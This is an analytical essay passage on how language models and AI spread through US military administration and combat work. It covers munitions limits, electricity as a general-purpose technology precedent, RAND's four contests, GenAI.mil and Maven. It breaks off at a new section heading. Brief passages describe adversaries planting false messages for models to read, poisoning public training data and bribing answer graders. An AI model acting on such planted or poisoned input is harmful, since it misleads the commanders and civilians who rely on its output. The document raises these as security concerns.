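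A speedup of 1.4 can still matter, because a force that strikes in 50 minutes instead of 70 can catch a missile launcher that drives away after an hour. Commanders can also change the other steps. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the most successful organizations were changing how they operate, not just automating existing work, according to Defense One. If a commander trusts a shared display enough to drop two approval meetings, the speedup will be larger than the formula predicts from faster paperwork alone.

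CSET's 2026 study of military decision software projects that AI could let planners rethink the 72-hour air cycle and resupply artillery faster with fewer people. It found that the main obstacle was getting data from individual units rather than writing the software. A language model might help by reading the units' files, but someone would still have to give it access.

### Software can't make missiles

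Missile stocks limit a force however fast its staff works. The US Navy bought an average of 86 Tomahawk cruise missiles a year for a decade, then fired more than 1,000 at Iran, or nearly 12 years of purchases, according to *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran* (John, 2026). CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* reported that US forces also used about half of their Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles. Manufacturers will need at least three years to replace the missiles used of these three types, according to an analysis that AP (2026) covered in May.

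CSIS, a think tank, judged that enough munitions remained for any plausible course of the Iran war, and that the danger lay in a later war, especially with China. But in July President Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran because of a shortage of interceptors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026). The Pentagon had moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East. Faster staff work could not have supplied more interceptors.

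Better information could make the existing stock of munitions last longer, which is why Stanley wants planners to work from a 90-day picture of it. Suppose that planners have 1,000 cruise missiles and normally assign one to each target. If they find that a cheaper bomb would do for one target in five, they can cover 1,250 targets with the same missiles. That saves 250 missiles, almost as many Tomahawks as the Navy used to buy in three years. But the aircraft dropping the bombs would be at more risk if they had to fly closer to enemy defenses.

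Faster targeting can also use up a force's missiles sooner. A force with 1,200 missiles that fires 20 a day can continue for 60 days. If AI lets it fire 40 a day, it can do twice the damage each day, but only for 30 days. That could be worthwhile in a short war but not in a long one.

The Pentagon is exploring AI for drafting contracts, so language models might speed up contracting for new missiles. Amdahl's law limits the gain here too. If replacing a missile takes 36 months and four of those are paperwork, instant paperwork would cut the wait to 32 months. Most of the time goes to making parts, assembling them and expanding factories. *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (Novelly and Williams, 2026) similarly reports that experts don't expect new weapons deals to fix the shortage immediately.

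### Where the saved hours may go

Time saved on staff work may not go to training or repairs. Commanders may ask for more briefings when they become easier to write. If each briefing takes half as long but the staff must write twice as many, they save no time. Offices may also lose staff positions in the next budget.

Checking a model's work also takes time. Suppose an officer needs an hour to work out a timetable for moving a battalion's trucks. A model drafts one in a minute, the officer spends 40 minutes checking it, and one draft in five is so bad that the officer has to do the work by hand after all. The average is 1 + 40 + (0.2 × 60) = 53 minutes, which saves only seven minutes. An officer who skips the check saves nearly the whole hour but sends out one bad timetable in five.

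Errors in timetables are a realistic worry. The Army War College tried Donovan, a generative AI system from the company Scale AI, in a weeklong war game in May 2025. Wilcox and Pfaff report that when players needed movement times, Donovan gave them guesses based on its data instead of calculated answers. Newer agents can avoid this fault by using a calculator or a route planner. But Donovan didn't improve, because the program that paid for the licenses couldn't fund the changes.

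Errors can also spread further when dozens of apps draw on one database. A wrong fuel figure that would have misled one unit when it sat in that unit's spreadsheet can now mislead everyone who uses those apps. An enemy could also plant such errors. Reed warned that adversaries might manipulate algorithms and cause "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". People who know the work well can catch some failures. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, soldiers switched off image-recognition software when they noticed its accuracy falling.

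Wilcox and Pfaff argue that officers learn from making plans. A staff that has debated three routes knows what to do when the enemy blocks one of them. If a model produces the plan in a minute, the officers may understand it poorly, even if the plan is good. They also argue that the Army will waste the technology if it only speeds up old processes, much as armies once wasted tanks by holding them to the pace of walking infantry.

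These objections are strong reasons not to count every saved hour as a gain in strength, but they apply less to uses where someone can check the result quickly and a unit needs it soon. For example, a clerk can compare a part number with the catalog in seconds, and the repair shop will quickly notice if the wrong part arrives.

### Which office work reaches the battlefield?

A practical test of faster staff work is what a fighting unit receives sooner because of it. The judgments in the table are based on this test, not on measurements.

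| Work | What a unit may receive sooner | Likely effect on combat power |
|---|---|---|
| Repair records and orders for parts | Working vehicles and aircraft | Real, if the parts are in stock |
| Resupply requests and transport plans | Ammunition and fuel | Potentially large, if trucks, ships and aircraft can get through |
| Contracting near the fighting | Local transport, water and fuel | Real, if local suppliers can deliver |
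| Personnel assignments | Trained replacements | Moderate and slow |
| Training schedules and range bookings | More practice | Moderate, if ranges and ammunition are available |
| Awards and performance reviews | Nothing soon | Small, through morale and promotions |
| Travel claims | Nothing | Close to none |
| Reports to Congress | Nothing | Close to none |

Contracting is office work, but a force abroad may need it to hire trucks or buy water within days. Three Army contracting officers practiced with AI and Maven during a 17-day exercise in support of the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to the U.S. Army's *Contracting personnel use AI, Maven Smart System simulation during warfighter exercise*.

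Reports to Congress are a poor example of AI making the military stronger, though officials like to cite them. No unit is waiting for one, and the staff who write them are unlikely to spend the time they save repairing aircraft or loading ships. A report may influence a budget and, years later, the number of missiles in a depot, but that depends on what Congress decides after reading it, and drafting the report faster doesn't change the decision.

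## Can an enabling technology shift the balance of power?

Several scholars who have closely studied the comparison between AI and electricity think that general-purpose technologies can change military power more than a single weapon does, although the change comes later and is harder to see. Analysts who discount the labs' defense ties often make the same comparison, but they draw a different conclusion from the fact that every large institution adopted electricity.

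Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, was early to compare AI to electricity and the combustion engine. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) called AI "the ultimate enabler" and said it was closer to those technologies than to a missile or a tank. He was writing several years before ChatGPT about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task.

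In Horowitz's account, technology changes the balance of power by helping a country win battles and by enriching the economy that pays for its forces, and an enabling technology can do both. How much the balance shifts depends mostly on how organizations use the technology. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the world's best at using battleships and saw carriers mainly as a source of spotter planes for them. The Japanese and US navies used carriers as mobile airfields and overtook the British.

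He left open which side AI would favor. If military AI stays close to commercial AI, rivals can copy it quickly, and the balance shifts toward weaker militaries as they narrow the gap with stronger ones. If the most useful applications come out of military research, or if computing costs too much for most countries, the balance shifts toward the early adopters, who keep their advantage.

His example of the machine gun also suggests that a technology can affect the balance of power even when both sides own it. Machine guns helped an army attack when its enemy had none, but once both sides had them, along with barbed wire, the result was the trench stalemate of the First World War. Equal adoption can therefore hurt whichever state has to attack to get what it wants.

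### No stealth bomber to look for

In a 2025 interview on the ChinaTalk podcast, host Jordan Schneider asked Horowitz what test would convince him that an AI system was the next stealth bomber or nuclear weapon. Horowitz replied that this was "the wrong way to think about it". He said that AI is a general-purpose technology and that people who look for its version of the bomber are missing the point.

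Small improvements in several parts of a military operation can combine into a large one. In a hypothetical air force, the damage done in a day depends on the share of aircraft that are ready, the flights each one makes, the weapons each flight carries and the share of weapons that hit. If AI improves each of these by 5%, daily damage rises by about 22%, because the gains multiply (1.05 × 1.05 × 1.05 × 1.05 ≈ 1.22). An analyst who examined only one of the four would miss most of the combined gain. Whether the balance of power shifts still depends on how much the air force's rival improves.

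The interview also includes a case of AI quickly changing the fighting. Shashank Joshi, defense editor of The Economist, said that an average Ukrainian drone pilot hits the target perhaps 15–20% of the time, and an elite one up to 75%. With software that steers the drone over the last few hundred meters, he said, the rate is above 80% after about half an hour of training. At those rates, an average pilot would need 1.25 drones per hit instead of nearly six.

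This software recognizes objects and isn't a language model. Horowitz also pointed out that Russia could fit similar guidance to the long-range drones it fires at Ukraine, so the same advance could help both sides. Still, this example shows that a particular use of an enabling technology can matter within one war.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

*Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) develops the electricity comparison most fully. Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University. Allan Dafoe worked at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, when they published the article, so he had a professional stake in AI, though a theory that predicts decades of delay does little to promote it.

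Economists define a general-purpose technology by three properties. It has great room for continual improvement, it has many different uses across many sectors, and it has strong complementarities, which means that its full benefits come only after related technologies change too. For example, electric motors helped factories most once engineers had also improved machine tools so that each machine could have its own motor.

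Aircraft engines fail this test because their range of uses is narrow, although they have kept improving and work with many other technologies. Ding and Dafoe see a clue in the fact that people speak of electrification and computerization but have no such word for aircraft engines.

They then ask how such a technology affects military effectiveness, meaning how well armed forces turn resources into fighting power. They expect its effects to be broad, to come partly through industry, and to arrive late. They also expect militaries with close links to a strong civilian industry to benefit most. Their evidence is the history of electricity from the mid-19th century to the Second World War.

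### Searchlights and telephones instead of death rays

Victorian writers expected electricity to produce astonishing weapons. An 1889 magazine described engines that would give enemy troops electric shocks, and an 1896 publication predicted destructive rays. In 1911 *Technical World* forecast that guns and explosives would be as obsolete as the bow and arrow by 1950.

Armed forces used electricity mostly for lighting and communications. Searchlights protected harbors from night attacks, electric circuits fired guns, and telephones and radio carried orders. Later weapons combined some of these uses. The dreadnought, the new type of battleship of the early 1900s, could shoot accurately at long range partly because electrical range finders and communications let officers control all its guns from one place.

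Radio also changed how navies fought submarines. During the First World War the British tracked German submarines by their radio signals, which many people later judged "the most important single factor in the defeat of the U-boats". British codebreakers also read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance, and its publication helped turn American opinion toward war. Clerks and linguists did much of this work at desks, writing down messages, comparing them and passing on the results, so a strict count of tasks would have made their offices look administrative.

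Electricity's indirect effect came through factories, where electric motors made mass production easier. The number of weapons a country could field depended on mass production. American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany together. Electricity was only one cause, since the United States also had a huge economy and factories out of reach of enemy bombers. Ding and Dafoe also cite a study by the political scientist Michael Beckley of hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987, which found that countries with more productive economies tended to fight more effectively.

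### How long electricity took

The table gives some of the dates in Ding and Dafoe's account, with the submarine for comparison. The submarine was a major new weapon of the same period but not a general-purpose technology.

| Technology | Starting point | Wide use or major effect | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power in US factories | Dynamo and light bulb, by about 1880 | 1920s | About 40 years |
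| Radio in the US Navy | Available from 1899 | About 1914 | 15 years |
| Radar | Hertz's discovery in 1888 that radio waves reflect | Second World War | More than 50 years |
| Submarines | First modern submarine in US service, 1900 | All leading navies had large fleets by 1913 | 13 years |

Senior officers delayed the US Navy's adoption of radio because they saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship, since a captain within reach of a radio has to take orders from shore. The equipment had little to do with the delay. Armies also lacked trained people, and even the leading militaries depended on volunteer technicians to keep their electrical systems running through the First World War.

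By these dates, the US Navy took about as long with radio as the leading navies took with submarines. The theory's long delay applies to the combined effect of all of a technology's uses, and a single use can arrive nearly as fast as a new weapon. The length of the delay also depends on the starting year. The lag in American factories is more than 50 years when counted from 1866, the date of the first dynamo that Ding and Dafoe list.

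They apply the 40-year version to AI. Deep learning, the method behind current AI, had its breakthroughs in the early 2010s, so they suggest that AI's largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. They think other writers, who expected AI to transform military power within 10 to 20 years, confused fast progress in a technology with fast adoption.

### Why Britain gained more than Russia

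Electricity helped some militaries more than others, and Ding and Dafoe attribute the difference to civilian industry. Armed forces needed electricians, but private firms paid more. The US Army paid its electrician-sergeants roughly $40 a month in the years before the First World War, while civilians with similar skills could make about $100. The Army also had to follow industry's technical choices. It preferred direct current for its coastal forts until 1898, but adopted alternating current, as civilian companies were doing, because separate power systems cost too much to maintain.

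Russia's military tried hard to electrify. It trained scientists and subsidized companies, and it had some early successes. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904 it became the first military to jam an enemy's radio in combat. But Russia's civilian electrical industry was weak and relied on imported parts, which the First World War cut off. Russia's electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

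Russia's weakness in communications showed at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, where German forces captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers. One of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians also could not encrypt their radio messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders. A former US signals officer and a military historian later blamed the defeat largely on "an almost total lack of signal communication", though historians also fault the Russian generals for failing to support each other.

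Ding and Dafoe use submarines to test whether Russia lagged in electrification simply because it was poorer or worse organized. Poverty or officers who resisted change should have held back its submarines too, but Russia did much better with them. It entered the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines, and one Russian class sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, compared with 15 for the British submarines in that sea. A small group of specialists could run a submarine force, while electrification needed skilled people everywhere.

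The comparison is clever, but the evidence for it is thin because there were few sinkings and Britain had sent only a handful of submarines to the Baltic. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case. They add that AI differs from electricity in important ways, such as its ability to act on its own, and that today's international politics may not resemble those of 1900.

### What the comparison does to the inference

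Electricity affected who won wars in the 20 years after 1895. An analyst who surveyed the world's navies that year would have accurately found that they used it mostly for lamps and bells, but would have been wrong to conclude that it would have no such effect.

Calling a technology "enabling" is therefore a claim about how and when it takes effect. It is a reason to expect little visible change at first, and to look for change in communications, intelligence, logistics and production. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to have more effect in areas like these than through autonomous weapons. But the label is not a reason to rule out change altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an opinion essay from the National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe AI as an "enabling element of state capacity" while arguing that it is reshaping military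 power.

The theory also doesn't show that AI will overturn the current order. Ding and Dafoe disagree with Horowitz's first scenario, in which a commercial technology spreads quickly and evens out military power. In their view, buying a dynamo didn't make an army electrified, and laggards don't automatically catch up. If the strongest military also has the strongest civilian industry to draw on, a general-purpose technology can entrench its lead and shift the balance further in its favor.

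The evidence about industry is mixed. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power in large chip clusters and China had about 15%, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. But China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, and models are easier to copy than power stations. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems if they can copy the abilities of the public models those systems are built on. If both sides end up with similar models, who benefits will depend on other assets. Goldman and Grossman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, call the rush to deploy AI "the wrong race" and would rather militaries competed on collecting data, building models from it and getting them into working systems.

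Under Ding and Dafoe's theory, the comparison with electricity also makes the labs' contracts more relevant, rather than a reason to ignore them. A military gains from a general-purpose technology in proportion to its links with the civilian industry, and a contract with a frontier lab is one such link. It is only a partial one, because Ding and Dafoe put more weight on a wide base of engineers who can adapt models to particular jobs than on star researchers and the most advanced models. How much a contract should change a forecast is a separate question.

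### Four contests in a future war

We can learn little from the electricity case about which parts of warfare AI would change. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, examines four contests that shape how militaries fight. The table's middle column follows the account in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. The right-hand column is an inference.

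| Contest | What the RAND team expects | What a language model might add |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity or quality | Large numbers of cheap robotic weapons beat a few excellent ones | Little directly, some help with design and software |
| Hiding or finding | Deception holds its own against better sensors | Planning decoys and writing fake messages |
| Central or local command | Leaders still set goals and local units decide how to reach them | Help for staff at both levels |
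| Cyber offense or defense | Defenders may gain if AI writes code with fewer flaws | Writing and checking the code |

The argument about quantity relies on a model of attrition from the First World War, Lanchester's square law. It assumes that everyone on one side can shoot at everyone on the other, and it measures a force this way:

**fighting strength = quality of each unit × (number of units)²**

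In the RAND team's example, 300 superb robotic jets fight 950 cheaper drones. If each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone, Lanchester's square law puts the jets' strength at 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' at 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left. Because the law squares numbers but not quality, a side with three times as many aircraft can cancel out a ninefold advantage in quality. Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang in 1945.

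AI affects this calculation by removing the pilot. A robotic aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat or years of flight training, and the RAND team estimates that China's crewed J-20 fighter costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft modeled on an experimental American drone would. At that ratio, 950 of the drones would cost about as much as 202 J-20s. The software that flies them would be an enabling technology in the strict sense, because it lets a country afford many more aircraft without making any one of them deadlier. The formula leaves out practical limits on real battles, since factories have to build the drones and the drones have to reach the fight.

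Language models matter most directly in the cyber contest, one of the four that RAND describes. Attackers have the advantage today because they need to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code. If developers use AI to remove most flaws before release, defenders gain, though attackers could also target the AI tools. The cyber contest could thus depend on software development and cybersecurity, which the Department of Defense listed under enterprise management in 2024.

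The RAND team says the US military might have to change important parts of how it operates as it adopts AI, and the advantage may go to the side that manages this transition best. The team doesn't expect AI to help a military that simply adds it to existing forces. The Royal Navy's experience with carriers suggests that being first with a technology doesn't guarantee an advantage.

### OpenAI's case for the foundations of power

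OpenAI, a supplier to the Pentagon, has published a version of this argument in *AI and International Security*. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) write that general-purpose advances and long shifts in economic strength have often influenced the balance of power more than specific weapons. Their examples include the telegraph and the marine chronometer, a clock for finding longitude that opened distant coasts to European navies. They also mention the stirrup, though historians have long disputed its supposed effect on medieval society.

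They expect general models to change what states can do to each other by force, which resources make a state powerful, and how well governments understand their rivals. Understanding rivals includes finding out their secrets, for instance by using public traces of a rival's behavior to infer what its cabinet decided. They leave aside narrow tools such as image recognition and the last stages of targeting.

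Their most vivid example of the first is submarine detection. Suppose that from 2030 AI makes research on underwater sensors ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made progress that would otherwise have taken a century. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles deter an attack because nobody can find them, and the United States plans to keep its next class in service for decades. A breakthrough in sensors could undermine that plan without any new weapon. This illustration assumes the hardest part, the tenfold speedup. Even with that speedup, a navy would still have to build the sensors and spread them across an ocean.

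OpenAI has an obvious interest in this view. If governments believe that general models underpin national power, they will buy more of them and hesitate to restrict the companies that make them. The paper proposes that analysts track a country's "National Inference Compute", roughly how much model output it can produce, and OpenAI sells model output. But independent scholars had made the historical argument years earlier, so it doesn't depend on the company's word. The paper also concedes that, in February 2026, either AI was not yet capable enough to change the foundations of a nation's power or nobody had found the right methods.

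### Will AI take as long as electricity?

Forty years may be far too long an estimate for AI. Electricity needed power stations, cables and new factories, while language models reached offices that already had computers and networks. ChatGPT did not exist four years before OpenAI's paper, yet roughly one person in ten used large models by the time the paper appeared. Unlike generators, models also write software and can help connect themselves to other systems.

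The forecast depends heavily on how fast AI is assumed to spread. If it spreads as fast as electricity did, a 40-year lag counted from 2012 ends in 2052. If it spreads twice as fast, the lag ends in 2032, and if it spreads three times as fast, the lag ended in about 2025. Because the theory allows all these dates, it is of little use for planning the next ten years.

Forecasters often disagree on this point. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, calls this disagreement the "diffusion crux". It cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. This 69-year gap is longer than electricity's whole lag. Part of it probably comes from the wording, since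 framing can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years. The survey is also out of date, since according to the RAND report some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier labs, now expect AI that can do most economically valuable work within one to four years.

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu, a prominent skeptic, estimated that AI would raise productivity by a total of no more than about 0.55% over ten years. If he is right, a country that got the whole gain while its rival got none would be only about half a percent more productive after a decade, far too little to outbuild its rival in a war. According to a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Acemoglu acknowledged in October 2026 that AI agents had arrived faster than he had expected. But he maintained that firms were still slow to adopt them in production.

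Evidence from businesses supports the second half of his statement. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of companies' use of ChatGPT, concludes that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment". Firms still have to discover where the tool is useful and reorganize work around it. The Pentagon's experience looks similar. GenAI.mil spread quickly, but its average user used it little in the first months. Access to AI has spread much faster than electricity did, but it is less clear that organizations change faster now than they did in 1900.

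### Could a lead of a few months be decisive?

Some writers reject the electricity comparison because they expect AI to improve itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in an essay that if AI systems take over AI research, progress could be so fast that a lead of "mere months could be decisive". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) recounts that he thought the resulting military advantage might hold even against nuclear deterrents.

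To see the arithmetic behind this view, suppose that two countries are six months apart in AI. If AI's abilities double every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If they double every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Segal writes that superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people in every field, could arrive in three to five years and would transform geopolitics, though he adds that it "is not a given".

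Horowitz doubts several steps in the argument. It assumes that AI will cross a single threshold at which its abilities jump, but they might instead keep rising with no decisive moment. It also assumes that second place is worth nothing, although a follower might catch up soon. Schneider, his interviewer, used the example of the Chinese lab DeepSeek to suggest that a rival could follow in about three months by training on the leader's outputs. That works only if the rival can query the leader's best model, so a lab that kept its best model private would be harder to follow.

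Horowitz also objects that a technical breakthrough isn't the same as government adoption. He worries that American companies will lead in AI while the US government lags, held back by its bureaucracy and budget rules, and that China will develop the technology later but use it sooner. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told OpenAI's researchers that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it. He compared an unprepared military to someone facing a feast with a jaw "wired shut".

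The adoption argument is weakest where AI needs little help from an institution. Pruet and colleagues describe "spiky AI", which has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. A small team with a far better model could find flaws in an enemy's networks without new factories, training or doctrine. Planning may also have a threshold at which a slight improvement has a sudden effect. If one side's staff can foresee the consequences of a supply move five steps ahead and the other's only three, the first side can set a trap that closes at the fourth step. No one has shown such an effect in a real campaign.

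For most of what a military does, the need to reorganize still seems to slow the adoption of AI considerably. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) draws on his time as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with officials, Ukrainian forces and defense companies. He finds that faster airstrikes in Iran neither brought strategic success nor changed how America fights. He blames settled habits, slow procurement and a weakened industrial base. His main case is autonomous drones, which are harder to adopt than software alone, but he expects software to face institutional inertia too.

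Steckler thinks that a full-scale war with a rival such as China would remove most of these barriers, because leaders would fund new tools and cut reviews. But the United States would still need drone parts that it now gets from China, and forces would have to redesign their training, supply and doctrine while fighting. He warns that it may be too late by then. The side that had done this slow work in peacetime would start with an advantage, and its rival might not discover that the balance of power had shifted until the war began.

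## Does administrative adoption lead to combat use?

Office use of language models probably makes combat use easier to start, but it isn't a necessary first step. In several US cases, people working on operations or intelligence had a commercial model before office staff had the same one. Still, if reorganization is what slows a military down, having a million people draft memos with language models may get some of it done in advance.

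The Department of War hoped administrative adoption would lead to combat use. When it launched GenAI.mil, it said the portal would cultivate an "AI-first" workforce and a "battle-ready enterprise".

### What office use prepares

People who use a model every day learn how to instruct it and where it tends to go wrong. One official told Vincent that staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly to make them learn "a different skill". In July the GenAI.mil task force taught sailors in the Pacific Fleet to build agents. But Emil Michael acknowledged, in Constantin's account, that many people already knew chatbots from home, so their skills don't all come from the portal.

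Administrative data may carry over to combat use better than administrative skills do. A planner choosing aircraft for a strike needs to know which ones can fly, and that information comes from maintenance records. In his January strategy memo, Hegseth told every part of the department to catalog its data at all classification levels. Any office that refuses a data request from the CDAO has seven days to justify the refusal. In July the Marine Corps' *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual* offered shared data on manpower, readiness, logistics and finance to AI projects across the service.

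Security approval for unclassified work carries over only partly to secret networks. Software needs an "authority to operate" before it can run on a military network, and ChatGPT went through months of security testing just for unclassified work, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Approval for a secret network requires more, but officials can save time by accepting evidence from an earlier approval, as Hegseth's memo encourages them to do.

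Together, these savings could take months off a combat project. Cameron Stanley said that the path from a public call for proposals to an authority to operate "could be 18 months", Defense One reported. A hypothetical combat project might spend four of those months on contracting, five on connecting data, six on security approval and three on adapting the software. If an earlier office project with the same supplier halved the time for the first three steps, the combat project would take 10.5 months.

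Trust in a model also carries over from administrative work to combat use, whether or not it is justified. An officer who has found one serious mistake in 200 draft memos may expect a similar error rate in summaries about targets, but a model's accuracy on memos is almost no evidence of its accuracy on targets. Constantin pointed out that the department hasn't published error rates even for GenAI.mil's office work.

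### What combat use still needs

An enemy would work hard to fool a model that reads intelligence reports, for instance by planting false messages where analysts are likely to find them, while nobody gains much by fooling one that drafts award nominations. A model could therefore perform well in office work for a long time and still fail early in a war.

Security approval shows only that software is safe enough to connect to a network. Testers have to measure separately how well it can tell a missile truck from a fuel truck and how often it leaves a warning out of a summary, preferably while someone tries to deceive the model. For combat uses, lawyers must also consider whether a target is military and whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians, questions that don't arise in administrative tasks such as processing travel claims.

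Combat units may also lack the computing power available to offices. A unit that loses its link to distant data centers would need to run a smaller model on its own equipment, and that model might make mistakes the office version doesn't.

An official told Vincent that GenAI.mil also had no API in September. An API lets one program send requests to another, so without one a targeting program couldn't query the portal automatically, and a person would have to copy text back and forth. The same official could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems.

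### GenAI.mil heads for secret networks

The department plans to spread frontier models beyond its unclassified network. According to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, James Mazol said they would go onto SIPR, which carries secret material, and JWICS, which carries top-secret material. Mazol also named special access programs, which limit knowledge of the most sensitive projects to a few people.

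Some of the groundwork is in place. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on secret and more highly classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) noted that the announcements gave no date for when the models would be available. Some companies were still settling the details.

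If the plan goes ahead, combat use will take much less effort to start. An intelligence analyst who uses Gemini for a leave request today can't paste a secret report into the same window. If Gemini were on a secret network, the analyst could do so with the same skills and perhaps the same saved instructions. Moving from administrative to combat use would then require no new purchase and possibly no new approval.

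But secret networks also carry paperwork, such as intelligence agencies' budgets and staff lists, so putting GenAI.mil on them would make combat use possible without showing that it was happening. Outsiders would learn even less from a single user count for all networks than they do from the present figures.

### Maven spreads into the office

Maven is moving in the opposite direction. It began as a tool for joining intelligence with operations, and the department is now adding data on readiness, supply chains and budgets, which Stanley calls "horizontal integration". The military has good reason to do this, because a commander planning a month of strikes needs to know what is in the depots. DefenseScoop reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg has also asked for a recommendation on how to proceed with both Maven and Advana, the department's platform for business data.

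According to a 2025 Marine Corps message, the service first approved Maven, AI software for managing battles, in response to an urgent request from the I Marine Expeditionary Force, a large fighting formation. The first license covered only selected commands, and only on the secret network.

Routine reporting followed in June 2026, when the service announced that all units would have to use a new app inside Maven for their operational situation reports (DefenseScoop, 2026). The app also handles reports on "operations, activities, and investments".

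Since 1 October, a new license has let every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, use Maven on any network its people may access. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the official message, which describes Maven as supporting "all Joint functions", a military term that covers everything from intelligence and firepower to supply. A supply clerk, an intelligence analyst and a targeting officer can now all work under the same license, so the number of accounts does not show the mix of administrative and combat uses.

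Having access to a system also does not mean using it. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that about 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August meeting on the system. That is roughly 3% of the active-duty force. Officials cited by Terrill say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day for intelligence and operations, so reading documents is a large part of what it does even in military work.

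As Maven spreads, the labels become less useful. The Marine Corps announcement from July lists it next to GenAI.mil as an "enterprise" capability, which could suggest office work, but US forces used Maven to find targets in Iran. Its main purpose has not changed. In March Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it stable funding, and cited the needs of commanders in war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

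### How long did "non-offensive" last?

Fortune (2018) reported that when Google's part in Project Maven became public in March 2018, a company spokesperson said the technology "is for non-offensive uses only". The software flagged objects in drone footage for people to review.

US forces were already using Maven's image recognition abroad by then. In the 2019 al-Baghdadi raid, less than two years after the project was described as "non-offensive", they attacked a vehicle that Maven had detected. In February 2024, image recognition helped narrow down the targets for more than 85 US airstrikes in Iraq and Syria, a Central Command official said in Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*.

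The label may never have been accurate. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Maven, said in an interview carried by techyes' *Project maven military ai katrina manson* that many of the military operators wanted to save American lives and reduce civilian harm, and that analyzing footage is "not offensive" in a narrow sense. But she concluded that targeting was the intention. When she asked someone whether strikes were meant to be part of the project, he answered, "yeah, of course". Palantir's chief executive later called Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who led the project, the "founding father of AI targeting", according to an extract from Manson's book in Breaking Defense.

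Google's label described the task, flagging images, but not what the military wanted the images for. The case is a good reason to distrust a supplier's description of intelligence work. It is weaker evidence about payroll or travel claims, because Google's software processed drone footage and so was close to combat from the start, rather than drifting there from administration.

Google's return to defense work fits somewhat better with the idea that administrative use leads to combat use. Hundreds of employees had signed a letter against the Maven contract, and management gave up the contract (Nolan, 2026). In December 2025 Google's Gemini became the first model on the GenAI.mil portal, and less than five months later the company had agreed to supply classified networks. The portal may have helped, but the 2025 contract already covered warfighting, so Google had accepted military work before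 the portal opened.

### From the consumer market to the target list

Language models can also reach combat use without first being adopted for administrative work. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that commercial AI models are entering military intelligence and targeting while governments worry mainly that AI could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Because of that concern, a 2023 US executive order (since revoked) set reporting rules for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Almost no model had reached that level when the paper was written, so the rule missed models that companies were already offering for military use.

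Their concern is partly about personal data. Commercial models learn from huge collections of text and images that include details about civilians, which are useful for surveillance and for choosing targets. The paper also argues that these models give an enemy new ways to attack, such as planting harmful examples in the public web pages that developers train on or bribing one of the many workers who grade a model's answers. Military engineers normally trace every component of a critical system to its source, which they can't do for a model trained on much of the internet. The paper quotes the Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and were "not recommended for operational use cases".

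Much of the paper's evidence about language models came from sales pitches and proposals. As Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge, the Israeli targeting systems they discuss, such as Lavender, aren't general-purpose models. But events soon supported their main prediction. Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership a month after the paper appeared, and, according to several news reports, Claude later helped with targeting in Iran.

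Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that militaries may need to keep their systems separate from commercial models. Office use would then do much less to prepare for combat use, because the two would no longer share models, suppliers or approvals. But a model built only for the military could still make errors and leak its training data.

### Do testing and human approval keep the classes apart?

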